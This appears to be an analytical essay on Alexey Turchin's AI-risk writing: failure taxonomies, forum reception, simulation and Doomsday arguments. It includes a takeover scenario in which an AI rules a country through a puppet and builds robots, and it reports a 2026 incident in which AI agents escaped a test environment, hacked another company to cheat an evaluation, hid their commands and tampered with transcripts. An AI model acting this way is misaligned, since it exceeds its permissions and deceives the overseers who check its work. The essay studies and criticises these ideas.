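Turchin and Denkenberger had already encountered this difficulty in 2018. They wrote that an AI that learned human values from the most popular television series might build a world like *Game of Thrones*. An AI that looked for the values all cultures share might arrive at those of tribal people or even animals, including a taste for fighting and killing. If it tried to move away from those, it might settle on nothing, or on the values of one particular group. In their *Literature Review* of AI safety researchers' writing on the nature of human values, they found several theories that contradicted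 one another.

Disagreement among theorists is weak evidence that their subject does not exist. Doctors disagree about what health is and still cure people. The argument is stronger against engineers who want an AI to learn human values, because they have to specify what the AI should measure, and their choice changes what they build.

### Who used the classifications

The earliest sign that a researcher had noticed the map of AI failures came before the end of 2015, when the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published his own taxonomy of the ways AI could become dangerous. He believed it was the first systematic attempt, and he cited Turchin's July post as an earlier review of how an AI might misbehave at different stages of its development. He described the post accurately, and it was unusual for a research paper to cite a forum post in this way.

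But Yampolskiy did not adopt the map's categories. He sorted dangers by whether they enter a system before or after people start using it, and by whether the cause is inside or outside the system. Turchin and Denkenberger call this a similar matrix to theirs "with lower resolution", and they thank Yampolskiy for his ideas. He probably influenced their 2018 table, which has time on one axis and causes on the other, more than the map influenced his taxonomy.

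Donors could also hear of Turchin's work through a long annual review of AI safety research on the EA Forum. The 2018 edition summarises in two sentences his paper on whether swarms of small armed drones could wipe out humanity. The reviewer reports his conclusion, that such drones are hard to defend against and getting cheaper but are unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, without judging it. His classification of AI catastrophes appears only in the bibliography. The reviewer said that a paper on the long-term future of civilisation could become the standard reference on its subject, but Turchin was one of its 14 authors. The bibliographies for 2019 and 2020 list nothing under his name.

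The reviewer explained that they generally valued papers on strategy less than technical research, and that such papers had recently done little to change their views. Nearly all of Turchin's papers were about strategy, so this silence doesn't show that they were bad.

He is better recognized in the literature on shelters. *Refuges* lists eight works for further reading, and two of them are by Turchin and Green, one on aquatic refuges and one on islands. The page recommends these papers but does not use his ideas, and it defines refuges as structures, which islands are not. It also lists a 2020 paper by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson on island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics. Turchin and Green published on islands first, but the dates alone do not show whether Boyd and Wilson built on their work.

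### A rival list on LessWrong

The fairest comparison for Turchin's table is *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019), a list that LessWrong users made for much the same purpose. It collects the causes of AI catastrophe, in the hope that if none of them occurs, most of the existential risk from AI will be gone. Wei Dai wrote the first version in a couple of hours and asked readers whether he had missed anything important.

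Turchin answered with links to his map and the paper. He wrote that people could now imagine around 100 ways for AI to fail, more than the "several dozen" in the paper. He said he had classified external behaviours, such as a war between two AIs or blackmail with a doomsday weapon, while Dai had classified the internal failures behind them.

Dai added three suggestions from readers in June 2019 and credited them to William Saunders and Michael Cohen. Daniel Kokotajlo took over the list the following January. By May 2024 neither Dai nor Kokotajlo had credited an entry to Turchin. A possible reason is the distinction Turchin himself drew between what goes wrong, such as a war between AIs, and why it goes wrong. Dai was asking why, so many of Turchin's examples did not belong on the list.

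One later entry, added to the list in August 2021, does resemble Turchin's work. It describes narrow AI that makes weapons of mass destruction much cheaper to build, so that many people could destroy the world. Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 classification already had a cell for AI that speeds up work on such weapons. But the new entry is labelled "Vulnerable world", which is Bostrom's phrase, so Bostrom is the more likely source, and there is no sign that anyone took the idea from Turchin.

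Kokotajlo had wanted something close to what Turchin makes, a full catalogue in which every item had a catchy name, a short explanation and a memorable example. He later admitted he had made only one or two edits, and years afterwards he suggested turning the list into a gigantic Venn diagram.

Another commenter on *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* doubted that people should work through such lists item by item, because devising a separate remedy for each entry would prepare them only for the dangers listed. The commenter preferred simple measures that deal with several entries at once, because these are more likely to work against unforeseen dangers, and gave the example of an AI that inspects code for harm before running it. Someone else objected that a thorough inspection could be as dangerous as running the code. The commenter suggested starting with code that humans had checked and using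 it to check the rest.

Turchin and Denkenberger had concluded the opposite from the length of their own list. They thought it showed that no single solution could make AI safe, and that safety measures must differ at each level of AI development. The list's length doesn't prove this, because one fault can cause many kinds of disaster, and fixing it can prevent them all. Some of the entries support their conclusion better. For example, giving an advanced AI good goals would not stop a person from using a much simpler program to design a virus.

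## Posts on AI, simulations and the Doomsday argument, 2023 to 2026

Turchin's journal papers drew few comments on the forums, while his speculative posts since 2023 have drawn hundreds, though seldom much karma. An October 2025 list of the LessWrong posts he made as avturchin has 20 entries from March 2023 to August 2025, with 387 comments and a median karma score of 15.5. The post on lucid dreaming scored highest, at 81, and one on why evolution might favour an ability to change subjective probabilities scored lowest, at −3.

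Six posts account for 80 per cent of the comments.

| Subject | Date | Points | Votes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a hostile AI is simulating us | April 2025 | 21 | 54 | 65 |
| Lucid dreaming | October 2024 | 81 | 47 | 62 |
| Quantum immortality | November 2024 | 13 | 22 | 55 |
| AI catastrophe without nanotechnology | April 2023 | 53 | 32 | 47 |
| Whether one can treat oneself as a random sample | April 2025 | 9 | 7 | 41 |
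| Changing one's luck by forgetting things | April 2024 | 14 | 25 | 39 |

Four of the six are about simulations or anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's existence as an observer at a particular place and time. Those four have 200 comments, more than half of the total, but none has more than 21 points. Readers will evidently argue at length about a post they don't much like. The simulation post got the most votes, 54, but only 21 points, so some readers must have voted it down. A lack of comments doesn't mean that readers disliked a post, since one about a debate on ageing has 18 points from six votes and no comments. The comment totals include Turchin's own replies.

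The list omits a July 2025 letter to the AI that may be simulating us, which has 10 points. It also ends before two posts from that autumn: a sequel on quantum immortality, with 12 points, and *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, with 68, which would rank second. Adding all three lowers the median to 15. The economist James Miller wrote *Warning aliens* with Turchin, so the credit it gives to Turchin's SETI scenario does not come from an outsider.

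### Killing everyone without nanotechnology

Turchin's best-received post about AI in the list is *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* (2023), which he wrote with sceptics in mind. In Yudkowsky's account of an AI catastrophe, a superintelligent AI designs microscopic robots that copy themselves. Turchin explained that an AI could make these robots unseen within weeks and kill everyone at once, before anybody could strike back. The robots would also free it from relying on data centres and power stations, which people could bomb or switch off. But many people doubt both that such robots are possible and that superintelligence is, so they give the combination a very low probability.

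Turchin therefore assumed that neither could exist, and asked whether an AI could still kill everyone. In his scenario, the AI first takes over one country and rules in secret through a human puppet, who might win an election. It then builds robots that build more robots, until they can run an economy without people. He guessed that this might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. Finally, the AI attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

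The argument depends on the robots, because an AI that killed everybody without them would soon lose its electricity and stop. This gives people something to watch for, which most stories about superintelligence do not. Turchin presented the scenario as free of miracles, but it assumes a great deal. He wrote that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy, mostly in secret, and admitted that hiding it could be difficult.

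A commenter saw no need for the secrecy. The commenter described an AI that runs a hedge fund, buys companies and votes to let AI make more of their decisions, and asked which lawmaker would try to stop it if the companies then did better and their share prices rose. Turchin had expected nuclear powers to fight once they saw an AI taking over another country. He now agreed that an advanced AI would find a way to rise without provoking air strikes, and that its robots would have to look peaceful, perhaps as efficient factory workers. This change makes his scenario more plausible and more worrying, because there might be no obvious moment to resist.

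Others discussed how many robots would be enough to start rebuilding. One commenter thought that a single robot with a roomful of equipment and some solar panels could do it from scrap. Another replied that the robot would wear out long before it could make new chips. Turchin thought one robot would probably fail, but a thousand, which a single factory might own, would have a better chance. He also expected an AI to keep at least some people alive because they would be useful to it.

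### Letters to a future AI

Turchin had been making that case to the AI itself since 2017. He wrote *Message to Any Future AI* on the assumption that an AI will read everything people have written about AI. His arguments fall into five groups. The simplest is that cooperating with people is in the AI's own interest. He also argues that people may be worth more alive, for example as workers, than as raw material, and that humans, aliens and later AIs could all gain from a general agreement to preserve the life and values of those who came before them.

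The other two groups are stranger. Turchin's "AI Easter eggs" are messages that make the AI unsure what kind of reality it lives in. If it might be in a simulation that tests its benevolence, it should always behave as if somebody were watching. "Philosophical landmines" are problems so hard that they might make an AI halt forever, an idea he had already included in his 2015 map of AI failures. He advises the AI not to read about the landmines until it has acted on the arguments about cooperation and simulation, but a system that learns from the whole text at once could hardly follow this advice.

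Turchin kept revising the message, according to proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021). In 2023, Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues published a similar plea, *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, which Turchin did not co-write. One commenter relayed a Facebook remark that compared the appeal to "arguing with a steel rolling machine as it grabs your arm".

By 2025 Miller and Turchin suspected that the recipient was already here. In *Our Reality* (Miller and Turchin, 2025) they argue that an AI with a pointless goal, a "paperclip maximizer", is probably simulating us. The argument has four steps:

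1. People will probably build such an AI.
2. Humanity is a fairly typical species, so other species have built them too.
3. An AI of this kind will want to know what rivals it may meet as it spreads through space, and can find out by simulating many species up to the point at which they create their own AI.
4. These simulations contain far more observers like us than the real world does, so we are probably in one of them.

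Miller and Turchin add a long list of supporting evidence. For example, they say that the complexity of the world fits their theory because the simulator needs an accurate model, and that the simplicity of physical laws fits it because the simulator needs a model that takes little computing power. They admit that these points conflict. Neither finding gives the theory much support, because they count both in its favor.

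A commenter objected that engineers don't simulate a car molecule by molecule. They said a simulator interested only in which AI humans would build could run many more simulations by simplifying them, perhaps with no conscious beings in them. Another commenter replied that our world may already be much cruder than it looks, and that simulating the brains of a few key people might be enough. This reply addresses how much computing a simulation needs, but not whether the people in it would be conscious. If the simulator can predict people's decisions without making them conscious, being conscious is some evidence that we are not in its simulation. Miller and Turchin list this possibility among eight reasons why they might be wrong.

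Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had tweeted much the same idea. He did not take it very seriously, because a simulation is most useful when it matches reality, so he would act the same way whether or not he was in one. Someone, apparently Turchin, replied to a similar objection that the owners might switch off a simulation whose inhabitants had discovered them, so even a small chance of bargaining with them could matter more than anything people did in a real world where humanity was likely to die out anyway. At least one reader wrote that the simulation idea had never seemed plausible before but now did.

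In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, posted in July, Miller and Turchin bargain with the AI, asking it to keep the simulation running and make people smarter. They make nine appeals, none of which relies on the AI's kindness. For example, they suggest that people might notice its blind spots, as researchers did when they made the Go program AlphaZero blunder by adding one or two meaningless stones. People could also look for weaknesses in its plans and give it practice in diplomacy. Miller and Turchin offer to start work before the AI reveals itself to the world, and suggest that it signal its agreement with "a significant personal boost to our wealth, health, or cognition".

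They also tell the AI that running the simulation for longer would take almost none of its resources. But in April they had argued that the AI fakes most of the universe to save computing power. If it is that careful with computing power, it will also notice how much it uses to keep simulating us.

A commenter asked whether a superintelligence that had worked out the need for such simulations could have missed anything in the letter. One of the authors replied that it could, because it runs trillions of simulations and ignores nearly all the details, and that the letter might slightly improve the odds of its noticing. The commenter then objected that the AI could not openly grant the requests without spoiling its experiment, since a humanity that has received help from its simulator no longer shows what an ordinary species would do.

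*Warning aliens* is partly another letter of this kind, to be sent by radio. Miller and Turchin want to tell other civilisations not to run any program that arrives from Earth, and to judge an AI from Earth by how it has treated its creators. An AI that knew of the warning would have a reason to treat people well. It would also have less to gain from taking over, because it would expect to spread more slowly. The warning would reach Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, about 280,000 years before a ship leaving at the same time and travelling at 90 per cent of light speed.

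The first objection to the post, similar to gwern's from 2013, is that very few civilisations would be at the brief stage when such a warning could help them. Turchin replied that the message could also ask for help, and that exposing the AI as possibly dangerous would force it to work harder at pretending to be safe. The second effect is a doubtful benefit, because an AI that pretends better is harder to catch.

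### The digit of pi and the seven coins

One of the nine appeals is a request that the AI make any shutdown painless, because some version of us would survive it. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so a person in mortal danger survives in at least one branch. Nobody experiences the branches in which they are dead, so some people conclude that they will always find themselves alive, an idea called quantum immortality.

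In *Quantum Immortality* (2024), Miller and Turchin test this belief with a thought experiment of Miller's. You guess the tenth digit of pi, which you don't know, and go to sleep. Somebody then flips seven quantum coins, and you die in your sleep unless your guess was right or all seven land heads. Your guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. If you wake up, you should therefore be about 93 per cent sure that you guessed correctly (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/128)).

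The puzzle is what to believe before you fall asleep. If you are certain to wake up, it seems you should already be 93 per cent sure of your guess, although you have learned nothing about pi. But the digit is the same in every branch, while the coins land differently from branch to branch. If your guess is wrong, which is 90 per cent likely, you will still wake up in the branch where all the coins land heads. So perhaps you should expect to survive because of the coins.

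In the case of AI, the guess corresponds to the hope that AI is less dangerous than it seems, and the coins correspond to pure luck. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone, but also expects to survive, has to decide which of the two will be the reason they survive. Turchin takes seriously the idea that signs of the luck might already be visible, and calls this a "future anthropic shadow". His example was a growing risk of war over Taiwan, which would cut the supply of chips and slow AI down. He says he has not proved the idea. It is also too easy to confirm, since a believer could count almost any setback for AI as evidence.

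A commenter argued that death is not special, using the example of someone who has never been given a fedora. That person could claim that the universe only lets them experience branches without one, and nothing in their past would refute the claim. Turchin replied that many-worlds implies a surviving branch but gives no special role to hats. People who receive a fedora are also still there to notice it, unlike people who die, so someone without one after many coin flips should be surprised.

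That is a real difference, but his arithmetic was wrong. He imagined playing Russian roulette 30 times with an even chance of death each time, and said that if everyone on Earth played, there would be a 1 per cent chance that anyone would survive. About seven people out of eight billion would survive. His figure is roughly right for 40 rounds.

Another commenter worked through the pi experiment and found no contradiction. Your guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right before you sleep and a 93 per cent chance after you wake, and anyone could check both figures by repeating the experiment and counting. This analysis seems correct, and it leaves a puzzle only for people who are sure in advance that they will wake up. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who acted on that certainty would soon vanish from nearly every world. Turchin agreed and said that acting on it would be a bad policy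 to recommend.

Turchin and Miller (2025) later published the argument in a journal, concluding more cautiously that people who hold both beliefs must go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning. The sequel, *Quantum immortality and AI risk*, lists six ways to outlive everyone else, including becoming the AI's hostage, being rescued by aliens and merging with the AI. It has no comments on the EA Forum.

### Even odds by 2082

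Turchin describes the future anthropic shadow as the Doomsday argument in reverse, because it implies that we live in the world best suited to survival rather than one that will soon end. He made a map of the Doomsday argument in 2015, and in comments from 2026, posting as avturchin, he gives a date for the doomsday it predicts.

He counts only observers who think about anthropic reasoning, and says that they appeared in 1970. He then applies a rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, which treats the present as a random moment in the group's existence. That moment has an even chance of falling in the second half, when the group has less time ahead of it than behind it. By 2026 the group had existed for 56 years, so it has an even chance of ending within another 56 years, by 2082.

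The chance that the group ends within *t* years is *t* ÷ (*t* + 56), which gives 57 per cent by 2100. The same rule gives a 95 per cent range from about 17 months to nearly 2,200 years, so 2082 is much less precise than it sounds. The date also depends on when the calculation is done, and repeating it in 2036 would give 2102. Turchin leaves out the mathematician Laplace, who analysed a similar problem in 1801, but starting the count with him gives 2251. Turchin accepts that the group could also end without anybody dying, if people lost interest in the question.

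The reference class is the group from which one treats oneself as a random sample, and much of the dispute is about how to choose it. A common choice is everyone ever born. Turchin objects that he could no more have been a farmer who never thought about the matter than he could have been a stone. He finds this "super obvious" but admits that most people disagree. He also grants that the class may be larger than he says, because he had such thoughts as a child.

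Turchin thinks the choice of reference class hardly matters. Counting all human births gives about a 5 per cent chance of extinction this century, and counting only people who think about anthropics gives about 50 per cent. He calls this a small difference for such a vague prediction and treats the agreement as support for the Doomsday argument. But the estimates differ tenfold, which is too much to count as agreement. A government might reasonably treat a 5 per cent risk as one danger among several, but it would have to put a 50 per cent risk before almost everything else.

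The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a different version, which compares two hypotheses about how long humanity will last. Suppose it has either another thousand years or another 100 billion, with the same number of people alive at any time. A randomly chosen person is about 100 million times as likely to live this early in the short history as in the long one. Someone who initially gave the short history a one-in-a-million chance would end up 99 per cent sure of it. Turchin calls this a known bug, because the argument counts more strongly against a future the longer that future is.

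He still finds this version useful, because the hypotheses can include what we know about actual risks. He thinks the evidence fits two theories equally well. In the first, humanity has a 95 per cent chance of dying out within the next thousand years, but will last for millions of years if it survives that period. In the second, it is certain to die out. The Doomsday argument strongly favours the second, so its main effect is to reduce the small chance of long-term survival that the other evidence leaves open.

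People often object that somebody has to live early, and that we may just be unusual. Turchin replies that the Doomsday argument's logic also correctly implies that the world is very unlikely to end in the next ten minutes. With his 56 years, the chance under Gott's rule is about one in three million. This example is a weak test of the argument, because we have plenty of ordinary reasons to expect the next ten minutes to be safe.

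Turchin, however, gives the argument itself only 30 to 40 per cent credence. A reader who gave it 35 per cent, and who otherwise put the chance of the end by 2082 at 10 per cent, would arrive at an overall chance of 24 per cent. This is more defensible than even odds, and it would help if he stated it alongside the date.

### Sideloading and the OpenAI swarm

In 2021, proto.life reported that Turchin was collecting as much data about himself as he could, in the hope of digital immortality. He later used this data for what he calls sideloading, which means modelling a particular person by giving a language model a very long description of them. His own description contains about 500 rules about his personality, along with diaries, poems and other texts. After about a month's work, he judged that one in five of the model's answers was exactly like his own.

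In 2026 he proposed using such a model as the core of an AI's values or as a judge of its decisions. The model would also preserve something human inside the AI if people did not survive. By his own count, the success rate was one answer in five, which is good for a portrait but much too low for a judge. He wrote that attempts to attract funding for sideloading and for the messages to AI had failed. His 2024 post on sideloading had also attracted little interest, with 13 points and four comments.

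Several of Turchin's 2026 comments concern a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the company disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. Turchin argued that the swarm was better at hacking than any earlier model and therefore more intelligent than any earlier AI, and that this was a case of uncontrolled self-improvement.

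The agents learned from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an improvised message board that reappeared after a wipe. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and reports that they developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. The trick spread through the swarm and altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined.

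But the break-in can be explained without the runaway improvement that Turchin inferred. Agents can share a trick without becoming more intelligent, and 1,200 agents can try many more things than one. OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that the break-in happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, where one would expect models to try to hack. The company's explanation includes faults in training and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way out.

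He also warned that rogue agents might have left dormant "seeds". He reasoned that a large model could not easily copy itself elsewhere, but the small program that controls it might escape and use a commercial model as its brain. He said people should assume a leaked AI is still at large unless they can prove otherwise, which he called almost impossible, though he did not claim that such an escape had happened. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), a machine-written summary, states that no agents left OpenAI's network, even though they broke into other companies' systems. Turchin's rule would leave the question open whatever the evidence, as his 2013 defence of the SETI scenario did.

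He had a stronger case when he asked whether the AIs that had helped read the swarm's transcripts could pick up its behaviour from them. The agents had tampered with some of the transcripts, so anyone relying on an AI to read them had good reason to check.
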